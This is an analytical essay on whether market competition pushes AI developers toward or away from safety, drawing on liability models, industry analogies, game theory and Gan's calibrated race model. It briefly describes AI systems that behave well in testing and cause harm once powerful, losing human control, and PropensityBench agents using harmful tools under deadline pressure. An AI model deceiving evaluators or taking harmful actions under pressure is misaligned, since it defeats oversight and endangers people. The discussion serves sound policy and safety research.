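Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and spends the same amount on safety. Adding new liability makes preventing each accident more valuable to the provider, but it also makes the business less profitable, so the provider has less reason to invest in it. Safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the accidents, and may fall if it cannot.

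The model leaves out catastrophes because it assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use and fall smoothly as firms add safety data. That is plausible for thousands of small mistakes but not for a single disaster. The model also gives no one an advantage for releasing a product first. Tsoy suggests that having several providers would lower fees without changing safety spending, but these providers do not race either. The model therefore supports the claim that buyers reward everyday reliability, but it cannot show whether they would still do so in a close race between frontier developers.

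### Cars and social media

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor say races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, with American examples including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say the races ended once regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves.

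Self-driving cars are their main example of the market rewarding care. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and leads the industry in safety. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively, had worse safety results, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, was facing lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

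Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused some of these differences in success. The best evidence is that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. But regulators took the licence away, so the case shows the effect of a market combined with regulation. A developer with no licence to lose would be under less pressure. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of money or engineering skill.

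Social media turned out differently. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies arguably paid too little attention to the harm this might do. They attribute the contrast mainly to how easily people can trace harm to its cause. A crash quickly damages the carmaker's reputation, while researchers still disagree about how these algorithms affect users. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the car's early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

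Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A single frontier model can serve both kinds of use, so its developer may face strong pressure to prevent some harms and very little to prevent others. Their argument also applies more to companies that deploy AI than to frontier developers, because they worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it. They exclude military AI.

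The commercial incentive for safety also depends on how demanding buyers are. Developers must produce good evidence that AI is safe only if businesses refuse to buy it for important work without that evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that concern about safety will delay adoption, perhaps for decades.

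### Can a leader raise its rivals' standards?

Anthropic claims that a careful company can improve the whole industry. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it thought AI's impact might rival that of the industrial revolution and was not confident that things would go well. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes the strategy that has become associated with Anthropic, in which the company would show that a developer can lead the field while putting safety first. This would make safety a selling point and push rivals to match it. According to the essay, Anthropic's chief technology officer has called this race to the top core to the company's mission.

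Rivals will match a leader's safety precautions if falling behind would cost them more than catching up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would lose $30 million a year to a safer competitor unless it matched that competitor's precautions. It will match them if doing so costs $20 million a year, but not if it costs $50 million. A leader can lower the cost of matching by publishing its methods, or increase the loss from falling behind by teaching customers which precautions to ask for.

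The precautions also have to be visible. Customers can see that an agent makes fewer mistakes, and anyone can read a published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will manage dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot as easily see how thoroughly the developer follows it. A leading developer may therefore persuade its rivals to publish similar frameworks but not to follow them as carefully.

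In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's statement, Matuschak complains that the statement does not discuss anyone's incentives or explain why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He expects that the company's founders, funders and staff will all face enormous incentives to speed up. His criticism identifies where the strategy needs evidence, but does not show that the strategy will fail.

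The usual evidence for this view is that other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. *Don't rely on a race to the top* reports that Meta took 17 months and concludes that the race is not very fast. Even a quick response would be hard to interpret because, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*, pressure from regulators could also explain why the frameworks are alike. Better evidence would be a costly precaution that rivals copied when no regulator was asking for it.

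The essay's main objection is that pressure to be safer does not make every developer safe enough. This matters less for unreliable products, since a developer that lags on safety mostly hurts its own customers and sales. It matters more when one careless developer can endanger everyone and, as in Polborn's model, draw more cautious rivals into taking the same risks. A leader may also lower its standards, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

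### Everyday failures and rare disasters

Customers learn about safety from failures, so they are poor at judging risks that have not yet materialised. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the chance of a clean record is about 99 percent for the careful developer and 90 percent for the careless one. Customers could hardly tell them apart, although one is ten times as dangerous. But if one company's agent makes mistakes in 1 percent of tasks and another's in 2 percent, a business will notice the difference within a few thousand tasks.

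After a disaster, damages cannot exceed what the company can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this objection. They write that if a very large company handles AI badly, it is little consolation that the company will eventually go out of business, because it might take civilisation down with it. They see such concentrations of power as the bigger problem and would rather prevent them.

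Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in capability could make customers' preferences matter less. A developer years ahead of everyone else might gain more by undermining competitors or seizing resources than by selling a product that people trust.

The table applies these arguments to five kinds of harm.

| Harm | Who suffers most | Commercial pressure to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes mistakes in a business's work | The business that bought it | Strong, because the buyer notices and can switch |
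| A client's chatbot gives bad advice | The client and its customers | Strong, because the client loses money and can demand a better model |
| A criminal uses a model to commit fraud | Strangers | Weak, because the paying user wants the result |
| People lose trust in online information | Society at large | Weak, because nobody can trace the harm to one developer |
| A rare disaster | Possibly everyone | Weak, because there is little record to judge by and the losses may exceed the developer's wealth |

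Commercial pressure could still reduce the risk of disaster if dangerous systems first fail in small and obvious ways. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, because organisations normally test a system on less important work before trusting it with serious decisions, and a system that misreads its orders would fail at that stage. It is harder to catch a system that behaves well during testing and early use and causes harm only once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by using AI to detect deception. If they are wrong, customers could be satisfied with such a system until the harm could no longer be prevented.

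## The view that the answer depends on sizes not yet measured

People who hold the third view accept that both pressures are real but object to predicting developers' behavior from either one alone. Social scientists raised the same objection to other theories long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Explanations that fit any outcome

Proverbs often come in contradictory pairs. "Look before you leap" recommends caution and "he who hesitates is lost" recommends speed, so people can find a proverb to justify almost anything they do. Herbert Simon argued in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that almost every principle of management had the same defect, because one could find an equally plausible principle that contradicted it.

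In one of his pairs, the first principle is that managers should supervise few people, so that they can pay attention to each. The second is that an organisation should have few layers, so that decisions do not pass through too many people. If every manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need three layers of management. If every manager supervises four, they need five layers. Both principles are sensible, but following one means giving up some of the other, and a company cannot work out from them how many people each manager should supervise.

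Simon complained that such principles "prove too much", since together they would justify any structure. He argued that Newton would have added little to science by announcing only that particles of matter either attract or repel each other. Newton showed that they attract, and gave the exact law of gravity. By that standard, a theory that competition makes AI developers either careless or careful explains very little until someone adds the conditions for each.

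The social theorist Jon Elster took a more favourable view of explanations of this sort, which he called mechanisms. He thought they could explain behaviour afterwards even when nobody could have predicted it. For example, a child of alcoholic parents may copy them or may refuse to drink because of them, but nobody knows beforehand which response the upbringing will trigger.

In other cases both responses happen at once and work against each other. Persson, discussing Elster's work, gives the example of learning to swim. Training lowers people's risk of drowning by making them better swimmers, but it also makes them more confident, which can lead them into danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that training halves the danger of each swim in rough water. Someone who then swims there three times as often runs 50 percent more risk overall, while someone who swims there one and a half times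 as often runs 25 percent less.

Competition may lead some executives at AI developers to panic and others to take more care, in which case researchers need to find out what triggers each response. Or the same executives may feel both pressures at once, and researchers would then need to know how large each one is. The third view is mainly about this second case.

### When a rival releases a better model

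Suppose a developer is three weeks from finishing its tests when a competitor releases a better model. Someone who thinks competition outweighs safety will predict that the developer cuts the tests short, because it loses more customers every week it waits. Someone who thinks commercial interest favours safety will predict that it finishes them, because it can no longer claim to have the most capable model and has to offer something else, such as fewer mistakes, which businesses will pay for.

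Both predictions start from the same event and assume that the developer wants to make money. To choose between them, suppose that before the rival's release, finishing a week earlier was worth $40 million to the developer. Another week of testing was worth $50 million, counting the extra sales from a more reliable product and the accident losses avoided, so the developer would have tested. The table shows two ways the rival's release could change these values, in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

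| | Before the rival's release | After, if customers switch quickly | After, if customers compare reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of finishing a week earlier | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Value of another week of testing | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| The developer's choice | Test | Skip | Test |

In both cases, the rival's release makes speed and testing more valuable, so both predictions are right about the direction of the pressure they describe. The developer's choice depends on the difference between the two increases. Testing started with a $10 million advantage, so the developer gives up testing only if the release adds over $10 million more to the value of speed than to the value of testing. The release adds $40 million more to speed than to testing if customers switch quickly, but $10 million less if they compare reliability, so the developer gives up testing only in the first case.

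Estimating this difference requires knowing how many customers leave during a week's delay, and how many a given reduction in errors would keep or attract. Anthropic's disclosure that models less than six months old bring in over 80 percent of its revenue is only a partial guide. It suggests that customers prefer new models, but many of them may be moving from one Anthropic model to the next.

A rival's success can also change how much a developer has to lose. A company that has lost half its customers has less business to lose in an accident, and one that is running out of money may risk a quick release. Economists face a similar ambiguity when they study whether competition makes banks reckless.

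The two predictions can both come true, for different kinds of testing. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe accepts that competition will reward safety wherever it is important for winning. He suggests reserving the word "safety" for precautions that do nothing for a product's performance. Suppose that a developer spends 60 staff-weeks testing reliability and 40 testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon. After a rival's release, it spends 80 and 25. A researcher who counted only the total would see a 5 percent rise and conclude that competition had made the developer more careful, even though the testing that matters most for preventing a catastrophe had fallen by more than a third.

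Dafoe's definition is useful, but if "safety" means precautions that do not help a company compete, then competition will tend to neglect safety almost by definition. Researchers still need to measure how large this group of precautions is, and how much of it liability and regulation already make worthwhile.

Rough bounds are sometimes enough. If the lowest estimate of what testing saves exceeds the highest estimate of what a week's lead is worth, a developer should test. Arguments about mechanisms can also settle which way the incentives point when there is no pressure on one side, for instance when a precaution costs money and no customer, court or regulator rewards it. The third view is therefore strongest where both pressures are large and their possible ranges overlap.

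### How an estimate of the risk changes the game

The AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on the chance of catastrophe, and at a low enough risk it can be neither. Suppose that two developers can each race or pause. The payoff is 100 for winning the race, −20 for losing it and −900 for each developer if there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one developer's average payoff for three estimates of the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe.

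| Choices | 2% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival pauses | +80 | +50 | −100 |
| Both race | +21 | −7 | −148 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −38 | −64 | −196 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent and a stag hunt at 20 percent. At 2 percent, each developer gains by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but both expect to profit from the race, so neither would sign a treaty to pause.

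The prize, the harm from losing and the harm from a catastrophe are the same in all three columns. Three executives who agree on these but put the risk at 2, 5 and 20 percent will believe they are playing different games. In a negotiation, the first may want no agreement, the second an agreement with penalties for cheating, and the third mainly an assurance that the other side has stopped.

The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a second racer would raise the risk from 20 to 30 percent, racing alongside a rival would be worth −242 on average, worse than the −196 from letting the rival race alone. Each developer would then do best to pause regardless of what the other did, so the danger alone would be enough to stop the race.

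### When firms race and when they hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calculates how dangerous AI would have to be for two profit-seeking firms to slow down without a government making them. This is closer to the kind of theory Simon wanted, which would identify what is false as well as what is true.

In their model each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot affect. There is no danger until the more capable firm's technology moves ahead of safety research. Both firms then face a hazard rate *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing at speed *g* to keep level with safety research.

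A firm developing at full speed increases its own profits at rate *α* and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, so that being slightly ahead of safety research is as dangerous as being far ahead. Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with safety research. If both race forever, the expected value of each firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

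1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

If both pace, there is no hazard but profits grow more slowly, and the value is

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Joint racing is worth more than joint pacing when

*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

If *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1, with all rates per year, the cutoff hazard rate is 0.10, or about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster over a year. With a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 10 times that profit at a hazard rate of 0.05, 5.9 times at 0.12 and 4 times at 0.20.

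When the hazard is below this cutoff, an agreement to pace forever will not last. Either firm can race and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. If the rival holds back, the racing firm earns more.

If the hazard is above 0.10, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about alone. Suppose the leading firm faces a rival that will always race. If the leader slows down, it gives up growth in its own profits, while its rival's growth hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone therefore costs the leader (1 − *g*)*α*, compared with (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) when both slow down. With the same figures, the leader will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 0.15.

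A year of pacing would lower such a leader's profits by about 14 percent in every later year, but it would avoid a year of danger. On balance, pacing lowers the leader's expected later profits by about 3 percent at a hazard rate of 0.12 and raises them by about 5 percent at 0.20. This calculation assumes a lead large enough to last through the year.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs separate three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The next table shows how the cutoffs move when one of the figures changes.

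| Case | Racing only, if the hazard is below | Pacing only, if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|
| The figures above | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Faster safety research (*g* = 0.9) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Growth that mainly takes business from the rival (*β* = 0.28) | 0.01 | 0.15 |

A hazard rate of 0.05 falls in a different region in each row. The firms race under the original figures, but they pace when safety research is faster, because they give up little growth by keeping level with safety. In the last row they could do either. Knowing only that the chance of disaster is about 5 percent a year is therefore not enough to predict what the firms would do.

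The last row is also a problem for the third view. Between 0.01 and 0.15, even perfect measurements of every size in the model would leave two possible outcomes, and which one occurs would depend on what each firm expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms in this middle region can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away. But if both already expect a race, neither gains by slowing down first.

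Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If their technology is already ahead of safety research, pacing requires them to pause until the research catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard rate of 0.12, the equations imply that two evenly matched firms would wait up to about seven months, but would race if safety research were further behind than that. At 0.20, they would wait up to about two years. So even a high hazard may not restrain firms that are already far ahead of safety research.

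Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between developing a capability and releasing it. With the original figures and a hazard rate of 0.12, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 3.2 years. At 0.105, close to the lower cutoff, the limit is only about eight months. Above 0.15, they can sustain pacing with a lag of any length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could in effect shorten the lag. Their example is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

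The constant hazard is a simplification. If the danger grows as technology moves further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount. More patient firms are then more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

The three regions also depend on the assumption that firms respond only to their current positions, not to how they reached them. Firms that take account of each other's past conduct have more options. Fudenberg and Koh show that low hazard still makes racing the only outcome for such firms, but their proof requires the firms to discount the future heavily. With the original figures and a hazard rate of 0.05, the discount rate would have to be above 0.45.

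Other assumptions probably make racing look too attractive. In the model, a disaster costs firms only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted harm to society. The model also treats development as free, whereas real developers spend billions of dollars on it and could save money by slowing down. On the other hand, the model has only two firms, and a third that cared less about disaster might race even if the other two held back.

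The values of *g*, *α* and *β* used here are examples. Fudenberg and Koh show which measurements would decide the matter but do not make them. Some may be possible, since a company's accounts contain some information about how profits change when it or a rival releases a better model. The speed of safety research relative to capability research is much harder to measure, since researchers do not agree on a unit for either.

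### What published arguments measure

The *International AI Safety Report* is a widely read survey of the evidence. Its 2025 edition describes both the pressure to cut precautions and the reasons to take them, and acknowledges that direct studies are lacking. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain how the price of an AI product can leave out the harm it does to outsiders, and they report that tests before release are unreliable. Both points suggest that developers may take too little care, but neither is an estimate of how much competition changes safety effort. Prices can leave out harm with or without a race, and tests may be equally unreliable at a company with no competitors.

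Other writers give many numbers, but these often measure something other than the incentives. *Racing Dynamics*, a page in an online collection of research on AI risk, gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on AI capabilities and spending on safety. The ratio compares $100 billion a year of investment in capabilities with $10 million a year of public funding for safety, so it omits what developers themselves spend on safety. If they spent $1 billion, the ratio would be about 100 to 1. Even a correct ratio would describe total spending, whereas a developer decides whether to spend a little more.

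The same page puts the cost of delay at billions of dollars a month, on the grounds that investors raised their valuation of OpenAI from $29 billion to $500 billion in two years, an average of about $20 billion a month. But the rise reflects everything investors learned about the company and its market in that time. Releasing one model a month later might have cost OpenAI very little of that increase, or more if customers had permanently switched to a rival.

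Another of the page's figures comes from PropensityBench, a test in which AI agents worked under pressures such as deadlines. The agents used harmful tools in 10.5 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model. The page presents this as evidence that AI systems inherit racing behaviour from their developers. But the test did not measure how companies respond to competition, and a model could use harmful tools under pressure even if its developer had taken years to build it.

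*Racing Dynamics* also lists twelve causes that affect the race. Seven are marked with an arrow for more racing, three with an arrow for less, and two are labelled "mixed". The page sorts the causes into strong, medium and weak influences, but does not estimate how much any of them changes a developer's safety effort. The number of arrows in each direction does not show that the incentive to race is stronger, because one large cause can outweigh several small ones. Media attention attracts both investment and concern about safety, and the page describes its net effect as unclear.

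### The claim that testing time fell by 40 to 60 percent

One claim does appear to measure the effect of competition on safety effort. According to *Racing Dynamics*, a page that cites the American research organisation RAND for the figure, competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations at the major AI developers by 40 to 60 percent since 2023. If the figure were sound, it would be some of the most useful evidence available, because it concerns what developers did and not just what they had reason to do.

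The citation appears to lead to RAND's *Extending Russia* (2019), a report for the US Army on how to compete with Russia. It came out four years before the period in question, so it cannot measure what AI developers did after 2023. No known RAND study contains this finding, and there is no known survey, company record or dataset from which someone could have calculated it.

*Racing Dynamics* appears to offer a second source, a table of testing times before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The last column below shows how much the midpoint fell from the earlier range to the later one.

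| Activity | Weeks before | Weeks after | Fall between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safety evaluation | 12–16 | 4–6 | 64% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 8–12 | 2–4 | 70% |
| Testing whether the model behaves as intended | 20–24 | 6–8 | 68% |
| Review by outsiders | 6–8 | 1–2 | 79% |

The page credits this table to an existing page in the same collection, then calls it "internal lab data" and describes the RAND figure as an "independent estimate" that confirms it. The table therefore has no traceable origin outside the project, and nobody can identify the RAND study. The figures also disagree, because every fall in the table is larger than 60 percent and so lies outside the RAND range.

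The 40 to 60 percent figure may still be close to the truth. Journalists have reported shorter testing periods at particular developers, independently of this page. But the figure adds nothing to those reports and is not a sound basis for setting the size of racing pressure in a model.

Even a well-documented fall in testing time would not by itself show that developers were putting less effort into safety. Thirty people testing for five weeks do more work (150 person-weeks) than ten people testing for 12 weeks (120 person-weeks). Developers have also automated some of their tests, which can shorten testing without making it less thorough. To show that competition had reduced safety effort, a researcher would have to measure the staff time and computing power used in testing, identify which tests the developer dropped, and compare releases made under heavy competition with similar releases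 made under little.

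## Putting numbers into a model of the race

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so anyone who wants a numerical answer has to choose values for them. Economists often do this by calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches chosen targets. Calibration measures the parameters indirectly if the targets are data, but if the targets are assumptions, it shows only what those assumptions imply. Gan uses calibration, with mostly assumed targets, to work out how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule, and how much of the difference comes from each cause.

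### The scenario

Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate writing software and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Three developers race through this period, each dividing its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months. If any of them causes a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, all three lose everything.

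The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development. In its worked example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent.

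Gan uses these figures to work out how much safety research reduces the hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rate over the whole period. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40 percent to 0.511. He then assumes that the assessors' regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. A hazard of 0.018 accumulates during the pause, because the early systems remain in use. Subtracting this from 0.511 leaves 0.493 for the rest of the period, about 36 percent of the original 1.386. A year of safety research must therefore remove about 64 percent of the later hazard.

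In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calls the link between the regime and the pause a modelling assumption, and adds that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

### What a month of delay is worth

Delay brings more safety knowledge but also longer exposure to existing systems. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. (Earlier sections used *V* for something else, a developer's gain from an earlier release.)

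Let *x* be the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Raising *x* brings the end of the takeoff period forward by *τ*(*x*) months per unit of *x* and raises the cumulative hazard by *H*′(*x*), so

*V* = *H*′(*x*) / *τ*(*x*)

When developers put half their computing power into capability research, *V* is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. The extra safety knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.11, and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.03. If all three developers took a month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

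### When a developer will wait

Suppose one of *N* equally matched developers considers taking a month longer while its rivals carry on as before. It would receive its payoff a month later, which reduces the payoff's value by a fraction *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

It would also be less likely to win commercial leadership. Let *Π* be the prize for the winner and *B* the value of the business that each developer keeps whoever wins. The prize's share of everything at stake in the industry is

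*π* = *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*)

Gan assumes that *π* is 0.5, so with three developers the prize is worth as much as the rest of their businesses combined. Another parameter, *κ*, sets how much the contest rewards speed. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*. With *κ* = 0.075, a year's lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

A developer that is level with its rivals has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and falling a month behind lowers that chance by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². With three developers, it falls by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three. Multiplying by the prize *Π*, and dividing by what the developer expects to receive, *Π*/*N* + *B*, gives the loss as a fraction of its payoff:

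*κ*(*N* − 1)*π* / *N*

This comes to 2.5 percent, so together with discounting the month costs the developer 2.75 percent of its payoff.

In return, catastrophe becomes less likely. But each developer's systems contribute only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone lowers the total by only *V*/*N*. A small cut in cumulative hazard raises the expected payoff by the same fraction. The developer therefore stops adjusting its speed when *V*/*N* equals the cost of waiting. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing equilibrium:

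*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together, so none falls behind the others and the hazard falls by the full *V*. A rule that maximises their joint payoff therefore slows them until *V* = *r*.

In Gan's baseline, racing developers stop delaying when another month would cut the hazard by less than 8.3 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this threshold, the hazard externality for 0.50 and discounting for 0.25. Under the common rule the threshold is 0.25 percent, so a racing developer requires a hazard reduction 33 times as large before accepting another month's delay.

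### Racing compared with a common rule

The table shows the outcome with both causes of racing, one, or neither. Gan gives every figure except the 37 months, which follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| What drives developers, besides discounting | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
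| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent can still be a lot of computing power. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06 percent of it at the end is more than the developer's entire supply at the start. This growth is also why halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end by only about four months.

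A government may not be able to wait 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If a common rule can delay the end by at most 12 months, the best rule Gan finds takes 30 months and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. For a country worried about a foreign rival, the 47 percent figure is a better guide to what a common rule could achieve than the 6 percent figure.

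If only one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. The White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in Gan's model, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's systems, so each would face the full hazard its research added. In practice, developers would probably delay publication or keep some research private, which would restore some of the competition. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

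### Why the order of removal matters

Racing and the common rule differ by 69 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe, and the contest's share of that gap depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

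The effects of the two causes multiply. With neither, a developer would accept a month's delay in exchange for a 0.25 percent reduction in hazard. The contest makes a month's lead 11 times as valuable, which raises the required reduction to 2.75 percent. The developer also counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the requirement to about 8.3 percent. Removing either cause would lower the requirement by at least two-thirds.

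Dividing the 8.3 percent into 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 therefore understates the importance of the hazard externality. If each developer counted all the hazard it added, the contest would contribute 2.5 percent instead of 7.5.

### A lower risk of catastrophe

The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the calibration with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the probability that Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In this calibration, a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, for an average of 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause on average.

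This happens because Gan infers the strength of the contest from an assumed speed, as he has no data on how much a month's lead improves a developer's chances. He assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, calculates *V* at that speed, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. In a less dangerous race, developers have less reason to slow down, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed.

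If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed research share, leaving no part of that share to attribute to the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the probability in his model should be higher because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, whereas people answering a general question also allow for the possibility that no such takeoff happens.

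Still, a developer whose managers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would race in this model even if there were no prize for winning. A researcher therefore couldn't infer the strength of the contest from the speed of development without knowing how dangerous the developers think the race is.

### How much the assumptions matter

Gan's calibration determines only the product of *κ* and *π*, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed fits just as well as a smaller prize that depends strongly on it. The next table shows the effect of changing the number of developers or the contest's sensitivity to speed while everything else stays the same.

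| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as sensitive to speed | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Two developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Halving the contest's sensitivity, *κ*, lowers the risk almost as much as the best common rule with a 12-month limit. If the estimate of *κ* were wrong by a factor of two, developers who would slow down almost voluntarily could therefore appear to be racing at full speed. The effect of adding developers agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation, although they divide a fixed total of computing power among developers, while Gan gives each new developer its own.

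Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, provides some evidence on the assumed research share. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. The comparable figure in the race model is 55 percent for capability and safety research combined. But the accounts describe a company before any takeoff period, and the 73 percent may include internal uses other than research.

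Gan refits the model with developers putting either 75 or 25 percent of their computing power into capability research. If he removes the contest first, it explains 92 percent of the gap in the 75 percent case and 90 percent in the 25 percent case. These similar figures only weakly support the result, because in each case he adjusts the contest until it accounts for the new speed.

The other inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and gives its numbers "for the sake of example". The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for some of them.

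The outcome also depends on how productive safety research is. If its productivity were a quarter lower than Gan assumes, racing developers would put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89 percent. If safety research produced no knowledge at all, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the race.

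### Safety effort and customers

In the model's race, every developer puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research. Racing reduces safety because developers have less time to learn before each new level of capability. The model therefore can't show whether competition makes developers put a smaller share of their resources into safety, or how much smaller.

Gan examines the effect of imposing a larger safety share on all three developers. With a 25 percent share, the probability of catastrophe under racing falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall further, but the developers respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the model allows. He finds a similar response when safety research becomes more productive. For improvements ranging from a quarter to a doubling, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction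 in risk.

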